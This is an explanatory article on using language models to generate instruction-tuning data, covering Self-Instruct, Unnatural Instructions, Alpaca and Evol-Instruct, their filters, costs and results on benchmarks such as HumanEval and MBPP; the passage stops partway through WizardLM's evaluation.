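# Generating Instruction Data with Language Models: Self-Instruct, Evol-Instruct and Their Variants for Code

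## What instruction data is and the steps of generating it

Instruction tuning further trains a pretrained language model on pairs of an instruction and a good answer. In 2022 people wrote most of these pairs, but language models can now write most of them. Four published methods for generating them this way are Self-Instruct and Evol-Instruct, which were first used for requests of all kinds, and OSS-Instruct and Genetic-Instruct, which deal only with programming.

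### What a pretrained model does with a request

Pretraining teaches a model to predict the next word in an enormous amount of text, much of it from the internet. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, pointed out that this objective is different from following a user's instructions. Kahn (2022), in *OpenAI says its making progress on “The Alignment Problem”*, reports an example from Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI. If someone asks GPT-3, the company's large model of the time, to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, it might well continue with a request to explain climate change to a six-year-old, and then another about the big bang. This is no use to the person who asked, but it is quite a good prediction, since a web page with one such request probably has more of them.

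InstructGPT, the tuned version, does answer. Its reply in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) begins, "People went to the Moon, and they took pictures of what they saw".

Ouyang and colleagues hired 40 contractors, who wrote good answers for a training set of about 13,000 prompts, and trained GPT-3 to reproduce those answers. This step is instruction tuning. Contractors then ranked alternative outputs, and the model learned to produce the kind that people ranked highly. The contractors preferred the outputs of an InstructGPT with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to those of the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. The smaller model had been through both kinds of training, so this result can't be attributed to the written answers alone.

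OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) describes the whole procedure as unlocking abilities that GPT-3 already had, on the grounds that it used less than 2% of the computation and data of pretraining. If that is right, the pairs mostly show a model which kind of text to produce, out of the many it already can. That would make it less surprising that a model could write the pairs itself.

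### What one example contains

An example has an instruction, sometimes an input for the instruction to work on, and an answer. Take a small programming task that many programmers have met in a job interview:

- Instruction: Given a list of integers and a target, return the indices of two numbers that sum to the target.
- Input: the list [3, 8, 5, 12] and the target 13.
- Answer:

```python
def two_sum(nums, target):
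    for i in range(len(nums)):
        for j in range(i + 1, len(nums)):
            if nums[i] + nums[j] == target:
                return [i, j]
```

The function tries every pair and returns [1, 2], the positions of 8 and 5, which add up to 13. Python counts positions from 0. The same problem can be a seed task, one of the starting examples from which a model generates new instructions.

The line between instruction and input is loose. *SELF-INSTRUCT* (Wang, Kordi and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a request for an essay on school safety, which can be written entirely as an instruction or split into an instruction to write about "the following topic" and the input "school safety". The paper also allows examples with no input, and a bit over 40% of the examples its method generated have none.

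For training, Self-Instruct joins the instruction and the input into one prompt and trains the model to produce the answer. It sets the weight of the prompt in the training objective to zero, so the model learns to write answers, not requests. It also varies the layout, sometimes putting "Task:" before the instruction, so that the model does not depend on one format.

### Why people could not write enough of it

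Writing thousands of these examples takes creativity to think of new tasks and expertise to solve them, according to Wang and colleagues. Majumdar, Noroozi and colleagues (2024) note in *Genetic Instruct* that for code, the expertise is the expensive part. Most adults can write a short story about a bear who goes to the beach, an illustrative prompt from the InstructGPT paper. Far fewer can write a correct function, and fewer still can write both a hard problem and a correct function that solves it.

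OpenAI's customers rarely sent instruction-like prompts to the original GPT-3, presumably because it did not follow them, so contractors had to write the first prompts as well as the answers. OpenAI kept the resulting data private, so everyone outside the company had to find their own.

One cheap substitute was to put an instruction in front of each item in existing research datasets for tasks such as classification and question answering. Ouyang and colleagues tried this with two such collections, FLAN and T0. Their contractors preferred InstructGPT to a common baseline 73.4% of the time, the FLAN model 29.8% and the T0 model 26.8%. The mix of tasks probably explains a good part of the gap. Classification made up only 3.5% of the requests that OpenAI's customers sent, while open-ended writing made up 45.6%. Wang and colleagues likewise criticize human-written instruction data in general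 for concentrating on popular research tasks.

*WizardLM* (2023), the paper that introduced Evol-Instruct, also claims that instructions written by people are mostly easy or moderately difficult. It suggests that this is because few annotators are experts and because annotators get tired. Its difficulty figures are weak evidence for this, since they come from ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that ChatGPT users, not annotators, chose to share. It seems right that people mostly ask for easy things, but the fatigue explanation is a guess.

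### The steps

Methods differ in what they emphasise, but most of the work fits one procedure:

1. Collect seeds. These may be tasks that people wrote for the purpose, an existing dataset or, for programming, pieces of real code.
2. Generate new instructions. A generator model sees a few examples from the pool, the growing collection of instructions, and writes more.
3. Make them harder. A model rewrites an instruction, for instance by adding a constraint.
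4. Write answers. The same model or a second one responds to each new instruction.
5. Filter. Simple rules throw out malformed examples; a model judge (a language model that accepts or rejects an example) or a set of tests can throw out wrong ones.
6. Remove duplicates and leaked test problems.
7. Train the student model on what is left.
8. Evaluate the student on problems that were not in its training data.

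The order of these steps can vary. Some methods remove near-copies before generating any answers, which saves money, and some generate a problem and its solution in a single call. Generation usually runs in a loop, and each pass is called a round. New instructions go back into the pool and serve as examples for the next batch. Wang and colleagues used GPT-3 as both generator and student. When the answers come from a different and usually stronger model, the training is called distillation, and the student's improvement may be due as much to the teacher as to the method.

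Reliable evaluation depends on decontamination, which means removing leaked test problems from the training data. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* compares a leak to giving students the questions and solutions before an exam. They may not memorise the answers, but they will do better than students who never saw them. SWE-bench Verified is a benchmark of real bug fixes from open-source projects, and every frontier model OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or specific wording from the problem for some tasks. Generated data can also leak test problems, because a generator whose pretraining data included a benchmark can reproduce the benchmark's problems as "new" ones.

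The four methods change different parts of this procedure. Self-Instruct grows a small set of hand-written tasks by showing a model a few of them at a time and asking for more. Evol-Instruct has a model rewrite existing instructions, mostly into harder versions. OSS-Instruct, which Wei, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Magicoder*, starts from random fragments of open-source code and has a model invent a problem inspired by each one. Genetic-Instruct both writes new instructions and rewrites old ones from a shared pool, and uses a model to judge which results to add to the pool.

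### Diversity and correctness

Most arguments about these methods concern two properties of the data, diversity and correctness. Diversity is how widely the instructions range over topics, forms and levels of difficulty. Correctness is whether each answer solves its instruction. A hundred thousand rewordings of the two-number problem, all with perfect solutions, would teach a student very little beyond that problem. A wide range of problems with wrong solutions would be diverse but incorrect. One would expect correctness to fall as diversity rises, since a generator will make more mistakes on rare and difficult tasks than on familiar ones.

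Instructions are easier to get right than answers. Self-Instruct reports that when one of its authors checked 200 generated examples, 92% of the instructions described a valid task, but only 58% of the answers were correct and acceptable. Researchers disagree about how much the flawed answers matter. Wang and colleagues argue that most still have the right format or are partly right, and so give a student model useful guidance. That fits the idea that tuning unlocks abilities the model already has. Their argument is less reassuring for code, where a program that is nearly right can fail on every run.

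Code has a great advantage because a computer can check it by running it. Somebody has to read the essay on school safety to judge it, and two readers may disagree. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, explain why running a program is also a better test than comparing its text with a reference solution. A correct program may share hardly a line with the reference, and a wrong one may differ from it by a single character. When the researchers computed BLEU, a standard measure of word overlap, for solutions from their own model, the scores of correct and incorrect programs overlapped heavily.

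Passing tests is still only evidence that a solution is correct. If the inner loop in the solution above started at 0 instead of i + 1, the function could pair a number with itself. It would still pass a test with the list [3, 8, 5, 12] and the target 13, where it returns [1, 2]. But for [5, 1, 9] and the target 10, it would return [0, 0] instead of [1, 2]. The test can also be wrong. With [4, 9, 1, 6] and the target 10, both [0, 3] and [1, 2] are right, and a test that accepts only one of them will reject correct code that returns the other.

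Not everyone who generates code runs it. Majumdar and colleagues call execution the ideal check, but they don't rely on it because software libraries may be missing and some solutions only make sense inside a much larger program. Instead, they check that the code parses and have a model judge everything else.

### HumanEval, MBPP and pass@1

Studies of these methods for code mostly report results on the same two sets of problems. HumanEval, from Chen and colleagues, has 164 short Python problems. Each gives the opening line of a function and a description of what it should do, and comes with 7.7 tests on average. The easiest are about as hard as adding 1 to every number in a list. The team wrote the problems by hand because its models had trained on a large part of GitHub, the code-hosting site, where solutions to most published exercises were already available.

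*Program Synthesis with Large Language Models* (Austin, Odena and colleagues, 2021) introduced MBPP (Mostly Basic Programming Problems). Crowd workers with basic Python knowledge wrote its 974 problems for entry-level programmers, with three tests each. Some problems are vague, such as one that asks only for the number of squares in a rectangle. Austin and colleagues hold out 500 problems for testing, but later papers do not all use those. *How Many Tries Does It Take?* (2026) uses a cleaned subset of 257, and *Improving LLM Code Generation via Requirement-Aware Curriculum Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses 378, so MBPP scores from different papers may cover different problems.

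The usual score is pass@1, the share of problems that a model solves with a single attempt. It is a case of pass@k, where a problem counts as solved if any of k attempts passes all the tests. Chen and colleagues estimate it by drawing n attempts per problem (they used 200), counting the c that pass, and averaging this quantity over the problems:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts out of n, so the fraction is the chance that all k chosen attempts are failures. For k = 1, the formula reduces to c/n. Many later papers instead generate one answer per problem by always taking the most likely next word, and report the percentage that pass. The score depends heavily on k. Codex, the model in Chen and colleagues' paper, solved 28.8% of HumanEval with one attempt per problem and 70.2% with a hundred. HumanEval has only 164 problems, so at a score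 of 65% the standard error is close to 4 percentage points, and a gap of a point or two between methods is weak evidence by itself.

The "+" versions address the shortage of tests. Liu, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *Is Your Code Generated by ChatGPT Really Correct?*, had ChatGPT propose awkward inputs for each HumanEval problem, automatically altered those inputs to make many more, and compared each program's output with that of a reference solution. HumanEval+ has about 764 tests per problem, against 9.6 by their count in the original. For example, ChatGPT wrote a function that should return the common elements of two lists in sorted order, but the function sorts them and then converts the result to a set, a Python type that does not keep order. HumanEval+ detects this error, which the original tests missed.

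Across 26 models, the largest drop in pass rate from HumanEval to HumanEval+ ranged from 19.3% to 28.9%, depending on the number of attempts. The ranking also changed. WizardCoder-CodeLlama, trained on Evol-Instruct data for code, scored below ChatGPT on HumanEval but above it on HumanEval+. MBPP+ similarly extends MBPP with clearer descriptions and about 104 additional tests per problem.

These benchmarks have long been too easy for frontier models. Wei and colleagues reported in late 2023 that GPT-4 Turbo had reached 85.4% on HumanEval and 81.7% on HumanEval+. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when the best models' scores are near its ceiling and too close together to tell the models apart, and they name HumanEval as one that saturated quickly. The student models in research on instruction data are much smaller. CodeLlama-Python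 with 7 billion parameters, the base model for one of Wei and colleagues' student models, solved 37.8% of HumanEval before any instruction tuning, so better data had plenty of room to raise its score.

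## Generating new tasks from a seed set with Self-Instruct

Wang and colleagues published Self-Instruct in December 2022. The method starts with 175 hand-written tasks and uses the original GPT-3 to expand them into tens of thousands. GPT-3 had no instruction tuning, so it was unlikely to respond well if simply told what to write. Self-Instruct instead gives it a good list of tasks to continue, because the model tends to extend such a list with more of the same kind.

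### Growing the pool

The authors and their labmates wrote the 175 seed tasks without consulting existing datasets. Each task has one instruction and one worked example. Twenty-five are classification tasks, where the answer comes from a small fixed set of labels such as "positive" and "negative". Variety in the seeds matters because the generator imitates them. It is more likely to write programming tasks, and to answer them with code, if the seeds include programming tasks.

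The prompt opens with "Come up with a series of tasks:" and lists eight instructions, numbered Task 1 to Task 8. Six come from the seed set, and the model wrote the other two in earlier rounds. The prompt ends with "Task 9:", and GPT-3 continues the list. The call ends when the model stops by itself, reaches a length limit or gets to Task 16, so it yields at most seven new instructions.

Wang and colleagues include the two generated instructions for diversity. The six seeds presumably keep the list from drifting, since a strange instruction that gets into the pool can share at most two of a later prompt's eight places with other generated instructions. There are about 37 billion ways to choose six seeds out of 175, so the same prompt will hardly ever occur twice. But each seed appears in about one prompt in 29, so a badly chosen one can influence a good deal of the data.

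The published settings for this step are a temperature of 0.7, which makes the choice of each word moderately random; a top-p of 0.5, which limits the choice to the most likely words whose probabilities add up to 0.5; and a presence penalty of 2, which discourages words the model has already used.

The prompt shows instructions without their answers. A wrong answer therefore can't affect later instructions, although an odd instruction can.

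### Writing inputs and answers

Each new instruction then needs at least one instance, which consists of an answer and, if the task takes one, an input. Before generating any instances, GPT-3 labels the instruction as a classification task or not. The prompt for this step includes 12 classification instructions and 19 non-classification instructions as examples. "Select the oldest person from the list" counts as classification, but "Find the four smallest perfect numbers" does not.

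For tasks other than classification, the model works input-first, writing an input for the new task and then the answer. The prompt contains several example tasks with inputs and answers. Given an instruction to reverse a string, the model might write "hello" and then "olleh".

This order works badly for classification. When the task was to detect grammatical errors, GPT-3 usually wrote grammatical sentences, as one would expect from a model trained on mostly grammatical text. Nearly every answer is then "correct", and a student model could do well on such data by always giving that answer.

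Output-first generation reverses the order by having GPT-3 write the possible labels first and then an input to fit each one. Under the label "incorrect", it has to produce a sentence like "She go to school yesterday", which it would seldom have written unprompted. This can introduce a different kind of error, because the model may write a grammatical sentence under "incorrect". The change also didn't fully solve the original problem, since Wang and colleagues still list unbalanced labels among the difficulties they observed.

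GPT-3 wrote the instances at temperature 0, always taking the most likely next token (a word or piece of a word), with a limit of 300 tokens. The program also cut the text off wherever the model began a new "Task:".

### The ROUGE-L filter

A new instruction enters the pool only if its ROUGE-L score against every instruction already there is below 0.7. ROUGE-L measures how many words two texts share in the same order. Suppose the texts have m and n words, and the longest sequence of words that appears in both, in order but possibly with gaps, has L words. Then:

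ROUGE-L = 2L / (m + n)

Identical texts score 1 and texts with no words in common score 0. When both texts have the same length, the score is the share of words that match.

Suppose that the pool already contains "Write a function that reverses a string", which has seven words. Four candidates would fare as follows:

| New instruction | Words | Shared in order | ROUGE-L | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
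| Write a function that reverses a linked list | 8 | 6 | 12/15 = 0.80 | Rejected |
| Write a function that sorts a string | 7 | 6 | 12/14 = 0.86 | Rejected |
| Reverse a string | 3 | 2 | 4/10 = 0.40 | Kept |
| Given some text, return it backwards | 6 | 0 | 0/13 = 0 | Kept |

The filter gets all four wrong. The two instructions it rejects describe new tasks. A linked list is a chain of items in which each item points to the next. Reversing one means redirecting all the pointers, while reversing a string in Python takes a single short expression. Sorting is also a different task. The two instructions it keeps duplicate tasks already in the pool.

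These examples are short, which makes the problem look worse than it usually is. The generated instructions average 15.9 words. Two 16-word instructions must share at least 12 words in the same order to reach 0.7, and an opening such as "Write a function that" supplies only four. The filter compares wording rather than meaning at any length, but it is most likely to reject short instructions with a stock opening, and many programming exercises fit that description.

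Wang and colleagues also apply cruder rules. They drop instructions that contain words such as "image", "picture" or "graph", because a text model usually can't process them. This rule would also remove a request for the shortest path through a graph, a standard programming exercise in which "graph" means a network of points. Other rules remove instructions that are too long or too short, duplicate instances, instances that give different answers to the same input, and answers that merely repeat the input. The remaining tasks go into the pool for the next round.

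### What GPT-3 wrote

The run produced 52,445 instructions, about 300 times the number of seeds, and 82,439 instances of them. GPT-3 labelled 11,584 of the instructions as classification tasks. The dataset cost around $600 to generate. The answers are short, averaging 18.9 words.

In the audit of 200 examples, 92% of the instructions were valid, 79% of the inputs suited their instructions, and 58% of the answers were acceptable. Only 54% of the examples were valid in every field, with a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points. If that rate holds for the whole dataset, roughly 38,000 instances have at least one invalid field. In one flawed example, GPT-3 wrote the instruction "What is your salary?" and answered it with a Python class containing a function that returns the salary.

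One of the programs that passed the audit is more worrying for anyone who wants code, because as printed it would crash when run by itself. The instruction asks for a random password of at least six characters, and the function looks right, but it uses Python's random module without importing it. The auditor marked the instruction, the input and the answer as valid. A person reading the code can easily overlook the missing import, but running it once would reveal the error.

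### Results on unseen tasks

Wang and colleagues then spent $338 training GPT-3 on the data it had generated. They evaluated the trained model on the test set of Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of research tasks with human-written instructions. The test set has 119 tasks with 100 instances each. They again used ROUGE-L, this time to score the model's answers against reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100.

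GPT-3 scored 6.8 before training on the generated data and 39.9 after it. InstructGPT-001, an early InstructGPT model that OpenAI had trained on human-written answers, scored 40.8. GPT-3 trained on a sample of the T0 collection, a large dataset built by people, scored slightly lower than with the generated data, at 37.9. Training on the benchmark's own human-written training tasks worked better than Self-Instruct, scoring 49.5 alone and 51.6 when the two were combined.

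As a second test, the team wrote 252 new instructions closer to what users want, such as writing emails, social media posts and programs. Two authors rated the answers from A to D without knowing which model had written them. They agreed fairly well on which answers were acceptable, meaning rated A or B (a kappa of 0.75, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The Self-Instruct model gave acceptable answers 5 percentage points less often than InstructGPT-001. The later InstructGPT models did clearly better than either.

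### Learning to answer and stop

Much of the increase from 6.8 to 39.9 probably comes from GPT-3 learning to give an answer and then stop, rather than from new ability.

GPT-3's starting score is suspiciously low. T5-LM, which also had no instruction tuning, scored 25.7 on the same test with 11 billion parameters, although GPT-3 is about 16 times as large. Wang and colleagues found that GPT-3's outputs were mostly irrelevant and repetitive, and did not end properly. The test set no stop sequence, so answers could run on. Extra text lowers the ROUGE-L score sharply. If the reference answer is the single word "positive", and the model writes "positive" followed by 99 other words, the formula gives 2/101, or about 2 on the 100-point scale. Extra text can also lower the human rating, since irrelevant text after a valid answer is one of the reasons for a C.

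Honovich, Scialom and colleagues (2022) isolated the same failure in the same month in *Unnatural Instructions*. They trained student models on 2,000 examples each and varied which model had written the examples. The student scored 48.7 on a validation set from Super-Natural Instructions when text-davinci-002, a later InstructGPT model, wrote both the instructions and the answers. The score was 44.2 when plain GPT-3 wrote only the instructions, and 4.1 when it wrote the answers too. GPT-3's answers often began correctly but then became repetitive or went off topic.

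Yet Self-Instruct also used answers from plain GPT-3, and its student did well. The prompts probably explain the difference. Honovich and colleagues gave GPT-3 only the task and the word "Output:". Wang and colleagues showed it finished examples and cut the text off at the next "Task:". The examples and the cutoff determined where each answer ended, and the student learned to end its answers the same way without them. If this is right, much of what Self-Instruct transfers is a format that GPT-3 could already follow when given examples.

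Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, tried to get a pretrained model to follow instructions without further training. They adjusted the word probabilities of the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2 with three hand-written rules. One raises the chance of ending as the answer gets longer, one penalizes repetition, and one changes the probabilities of 15 particular tokens throughout. A model judge compared the answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model. The unmodified model won 2.4% of the comparisons, and the model with the rules won 24.4%. Removing the rule about ending lowered the win rate to 10.4%, the biggest drop from removing any one rule. Equal quality would mean a 50% win rate, so the rules recover only part of the effect of instruction tuning.

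In another experiment, Hewitt and colleagues trained Llama-2 on only 374 short Python problems from MBPP. It then won 16.9% of the comparisons on general requests, many of them unrelated to code. The training more likely revealed an ability the model already had, since Python exercises are unlikely to have taught it to explain the names of US states.

Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026) measured the size of such adaptations in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*. They used the length of the shortest program they could find that makes a given model perform well on a task, counting any training data or changed parameters as part of the program. Their tasks covered mathematics, translation and instruction following, and for some of them 151 kilobytes, about the size of one photograph, was enough for strong performance. They also cite critics who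 object that performance on many tasks keeps improving through a significant amount of further training, which would be odd if training only revealed abilities the model already had.

Self-Instruct's results on data size fit both sides. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-3 on subsets of different sizes, starting with the 175 seeds alone. On Super-Natural Instructions, the improvement levelled off after a few hundred instructions. On the 252 user-oriented instructions, human ratings kept rising up to 16,000 instructions and then nearly levelled off. A few hundred examples should be plenty to learn when to stop. The slower improvement in human ratings probably comes from something else, perhaps practice with many kinds of request. Wang and colleagues suggest instead that the improvement on Super-Natural Instructions levelled off early because their data has little in common with typical research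 tasks. The last 36,000 instructions added little, but training on a stronger model's better answers to the same instructions raised the ratings further.

The strongest sign that the data taught format more than ability comes from a different model. Wang, Ivison and colleagues (2023), in *How Far Can Camels Go?*, trained LLaMA, Meta's openly available model, separately on a dozen instruction datasets. Training the 13-billion-parameter version on the Self-Instruct data lowered its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, from 42.3 to 30.4. The share of HumanEval problems it solved within ten attempts fell from 28.6% to 12.5%. LLaMA could already produce answers in the form these tests required, so learning the format could help it little, while the errors in the data could do a lot of harm. Those errors also came from another model, whereas GPT-3 had been tuned on its own output.

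### Unnatural Instructions and Alpaca

Two other datasets from the same months use the same basic idea but implement it differently. Honovich and colleagues built Unnatural Instructions from only 15 seeds, taken from the training part of Super-Natural Instructions and divided into five fixed sets of three. Each prompt shows one set as Examples 1 to 3 and leaves Example 4 for the model to write. The pool of examples does not grow. Variety comes from very random sampling, with a top-p of 0.99, and deduplication removes only exact copies.

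In Unnatural Instructions, text-davinci-002 first wrote the instructions and inputs with high randomness, for variety, and then wrote the answers with none, for accuracy. When everything was generated in one random pass instead, the score of the model trained on the data fell from 46.9 to 45.2. The choice of seed set, each containing three examples, mattered more. Four of the five seed sets gave scores between 46.0 and 46.9, and the fifth gave 41.9. Only one of the fifth set's examples stated what form the answer had to take, and most of the instructions generated from that set didn't state it either.

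This gave 68,478 examples. The model then reworded the instructions, often more informally, while the inputs and answers stayed the same, which raised the total to 240,670. The rewordings raised scores on three of the four benchmarks. The score on BIG-bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, rose from 16.0 to 28.1 in the benchmark's original format. The score on Super-Natural Instructions fell from 51.9 to 49.3, probably because the original wording matched that benchmark's style.

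Honovich and colleagues also compared generated data directly with human-written data, training the same 11-billion-parameter student separately on 64,000 examples of each. Training on the human data gave a higher score on that data's own benchmark (54.0 to 51.9), while training on the generated data gave a higher score on LMentry, a test of basic language abilities (42.0 to 34.6). Each generated example cost about 2 cents, compared with an assumed 50 cents for a human-written one. The student kept improving up to the full 64,000 examples, unlike the GPT-3 students in the Self-Instruct study, though the two studies used different students and tests.

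Unnatural Instructions reports that 56.5% of 200 audited examples were correct, only slightly more than Self-Instruct's 54%, even though it used a stronger generator. Each team judged its own data by its own standards, so the figures are only roughly comparable.

Stanford's *Alpaca* (Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues, March 2023) kept the 175 Self-Instruct seeds but changed the generator to text-davinci-003, then the newest InstructGPT model. Generating 52,000 examples cost less than $500, and training the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them took three hours and cost less than $100.

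The code released by tatsu-lab, the project's GitHub account, uses a much simpler procedure. Each prompt contains three seed tasks with answers, and the model extends the list to nearly 20, writing instructions, inputs and answers together. The procedure has no classification step or output-first generation. The program still compares each new instruction with all the earlier ones, using the ROUGE-L formula above and the same threshold of 0.7. But it draws the examples for its prompts only from the seeds, never from the model's output, so it no longer does the bootstrapping that gave Self-Instruct its name.

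Some of the filters are poorly suited to collecting programming data. They drop every instruction that begins "Write a program", because text-davinci-003 tended to add those words to existing tasks, which left it unclear whether the answer should be a program or its result. They also drop any instruction containing "file", "map" or "graph", which are common words in programming. Code Alpaca later adapted the same approach to code.

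Both datasets involve distillation from an InstructGPT model. The scores in the lower half of this table are from Wang, Ivison and colleagues, who trained the same 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on each dataset:

| | Self-Instruct | Unnatural Instructions | Alpaca |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seeds | 175 | 15 | The same 175 |
| Generator | GPT-3 | text-davinci-002 | text-davinci-003 |
| Examples in each prompt | 8 | 3 | 3 |
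| Generated instructions return to prompts | Yes | No | No |
| Training examples | 82,439 | 68,478 | 52,002 |
| MMLU (42.3 before tuning) | 30.4 | 46.4 | 45.0 |
| School mathematics (14.5 before) | 11.0 | 8.0 | 9.5 |
| HumanEval, ten attempts (28.6 before) | 12.5 | 23.9 | 29.9 |
| Wins against text-davinci-003 | 5.0% | 8.4% | 21.9% |

The two datasets with tuned generators mostly do better, but all three datasets made LLaMA worse at school mathematics, and all but Alpaca made it worse at programming. We can't tell from the table whether Self-Instruct's loop is better or worse than a fixed set of seeds, because the generator changed along with the procedure and is the more likely cause of the differences.

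The last row also conflicts with the result that made Alpaca famous. Taori and colleagues compared their model with text-davinci-003 on the Self-Instruct team's user-oriented instructions, and Alpaca won 90 comparisons to 89. Five of the authors judged the answers blind. In the table, a larger LLaMA trained on the same data wins only 21.9% of the time against the same opponent, with GPT-4 as the judge. Neither figure is fully reliable. GPT-4 favours long and varied answers, as Wang, Ivison and colleagues found, and Alpaca's are short. With only 179 comparisons in the human evaluation, the true win rate could easily be several points above or below 50%. Taori and colleagues cautioned that their test was limited in scale and diversity. They also noticed that Alpaca made up facts more often than text-davinci-003 did, and that it named Dar es Salaam as the capital of Tanzania, which stopped being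 true in 1974.

### The limits of a model's own ideas

Wang and colleagues name several limits of Self-Instruct, all of which follow from its reliance on what the generator already produces easily. They expect it to work best with large models, which people without much computing power may be unable to use. They also worry that repeated rounds will amplify social biases, such as stereotypes about gender or race. This is plausible because none of the filters screens for stereotypes, and a stereotyped instruction that passes them can serve as an example for generating more. When the examples come only from fixed seeds, as in Alpaca, bias can't build up this way, but the data still inherits the generator's biases.

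For programming, the method's most important limitation is its bias toward common tasks. Language models do best on what occurs often in their pretraining text, so Wang and colleagues would not be surprised if most of the gains were on familiar requests and the student remained weak on unusual ones, though they did not test this. For code, one would expect many tasks like reversing a string in Python and very few in rare languages. The ROUGE-L filter does not correct the imbalance, because it accepts repeats of a familiar exercise if they are worded differently. The prompt also includes no instruction to make the tasks harder.

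## Rewriting instructions to be harder with Evol-Instruct

Can Xu, Qingfeng Sun and colleagues, most of them at Microsoft, published Evol-Instruct in April 2023 in *WizardLM*. Self-Instruct shows a model several tasks and has it write another, which gives no control over how hard the new task is. Evol-Instruct instead gives ChatGPT one existing instruction and directions for changing it.

Evol-Instruct uses six meta-instructions, which are prompts that tell a model how to rewrite another instruction. Five make a task harder, and one creates a new, rarer task in the same domain.

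### The six prompts

Four of the prompts are identical except for one sentence. They ask ChatGPT to act as a "Prompt Rewriter" and make an instruction "a bit harder" for systems such as ChatGPT and GPT-4. People must still be able to understand and answer the new version. It must keep any table, code or input from the original, and can add only 10 to 20 words.

The table gives the part that differs and the two remaining prompts. The last column has an invented example for each, based on the problem of finding two numbers in a list that sum to a target.

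| Prompt | What ChatGPT must do | Possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Add constraints | Add one more constraint or requirement | Go through the list only once |
| Deepen | If the instruction asks about some issue, increase the depth and breadth of the question | Also explain when a list has several valid pairs |
| Concretize | Replace general concepts with more specific ones | Find two groceries whose prices add up to the balance of a gift card |
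| Add reasoning steps | If a few simple thoughts would solve the task, explicitly request reasoning in several steps | Show step by step how to rule out the other pairs |
| Complicate the input | Add data in a given format, such as XML, JSON, a SQL database or Python code | Take the numbers from a JSON file of bank transactions |
| Create a rarer task | Write a brand new instruction in the same domain, similar in length and difficulty but rarer | Find two dates in a list that are a given number of days apart |

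The word limit is meant to make difficulty rise gradually. Xu and colleagues expect that a dataset full of extremely complex instructions would make the student model generalize worse. This is plausible, but they report no experiment with a different limit.

The prompt for complicating the input does not include the limit. It includes worked examples, and one of them expands a ten-word remark about fetching XML data into a page with the data, the PHP code and a request for help, much like a post on a programming forum.

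The prompt for rarer tasks is meant to counter the bias toward common tasks that limits Self-Instruct. But ChatGPT still determines what counts as rare, and the paper's main evidence that topics became more varied is a cluster plot. Researchers later wrote five different rewriting prompts for programming.

### One instruction through three rewrites

Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Tag-Evol*, applied Evol-Instruct to an instruction to reverse a string. The rewriter was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, an openly available model. In substance, the instruction became:

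- Original: Reverse the string given in the input.
- Round 1: Reverse the string, and explain the steps of the algorithm and its time complexity (how the running time grows with the input).
- Round 2: Reverse the alphanumeric string, describe the recursive steps, and give the time complexity in Big O notation.
- Round 3: Reverse the hexadecimal string, do everything from round 2, and consider how the length of the string affects performance.

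The program has hardly changed between the first instruction and the last, although the last looks much harder. Reversing a hexadecimal string is the same as reversing any other. Big O notation already describes how the running time depends on length, so the round 3 instruction contains the same request twice. Only the request for recursion, where a function calls itself, affects the code, and it makes the code worse. A simple recursive version in Python crashes on a string of a few thousand characters, because Python limits how deeply a function can call itself. Training on this example might improve a student model's explanations, but would teach it little about programming.

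Some of the rewrites that Xu and colleagues use to illustrate their method have worse problems. One rewrite of "1+1=?" asks how to prove that 1 + 1 = 2 "in the Goldbach Conjecture", which makes no sense because the conjecture is about writing even numbers as sums of two primes. Another gives Python code that picks a random whole number x and asks for the value of a formula containing x, so the question has no single answer. The code also writes "x squared" with ^, which is not the power operator in Python.

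### Four grounds for discarding a rewrite

ChatGPT then answers each new instruction. Its prompt for this step is just the instruction. The program discards the rewrite if any of these is true:

1. ChatGPT compares the old and new instructions and judges them equal, meaning that they have the same requirements and the same depth and breadth.
2. The answer contains the word "sorry" and is shorter than 80 words, which often means that ChatGPT could not handle the instruction.
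3. The answer contains only punctuation and stop words (very common words such as "the" and "of").
4. The new instruction contains phrases from the meta-instruction, such as "given prompt" or "rewritten prompt".

None of these rules checks whether the answer is right, or whether the instruction has a right answer at all. The second comes closest, but it only catches answers in which ChatGPT apologizes, so a confident wrong answer stays in the data. It also removes some good examples, such as a request for a two-sentence apology to a neighbour, where a good answer would be short and probably contain "sorry".

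When a rewrite fails, the old instruction returns to the pool unchanged and gets another chance in the next round.

### Four rounds in numbers

Xu and colleagues started from the 52,000 Alpaca instructions and ran four rounds. They count three calls to ChatGPT per instruction per round, presumably one to rewrite the instruction, one to answer it and one to compare it with the old version, for a total of 52,000 × 4 × 3 = 624,000 calls.

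They ended up with about 250,000 instructions. Four rounds can produce at most 208,000 rewrites, so this total must include the 52,000 originals. That means about 198,000 rewrites passed the filters and only around 5% failed. The examples above suggest that so few failed because the filters missed most of the bad rewrites, not because ChatGPT seldom made them.

In each round, every instruction gets one of the six prompts at random, with equal probability. The chance that an instruction never gets the prompt for rarer tasks in four rounds is (5/6)^4, or about 48%, so nearly half of the instructions keep their original task and only become harder. The chance that all four draws are different is (6 × 5 × 4 × 3)/6^4, or about 28%, so most instructions go through the same kind of change at least twice. Something like this probably happened to the string above, which became alphanumeric and then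 hexadecimal.

### How well WizardLM did

Xu and colleagues drew 70,000 of the 250,000 examples at random and trained the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on them to produce WizardLM. Its training set was the same size as that of Vicuna, a LLaMA model trained on ShareGPT conversations.

Ten annotators then compared answers to 218 test instructions without knowing which model had written them. *WizardLM* reports that they preferred WizardLM's answer 28.0% of the time and ChatGPT's 40.8% of the time, and the rest were ties. On the hardest instructions, they preferred WizardLM's answer more often, 42.9% to 35.0%.

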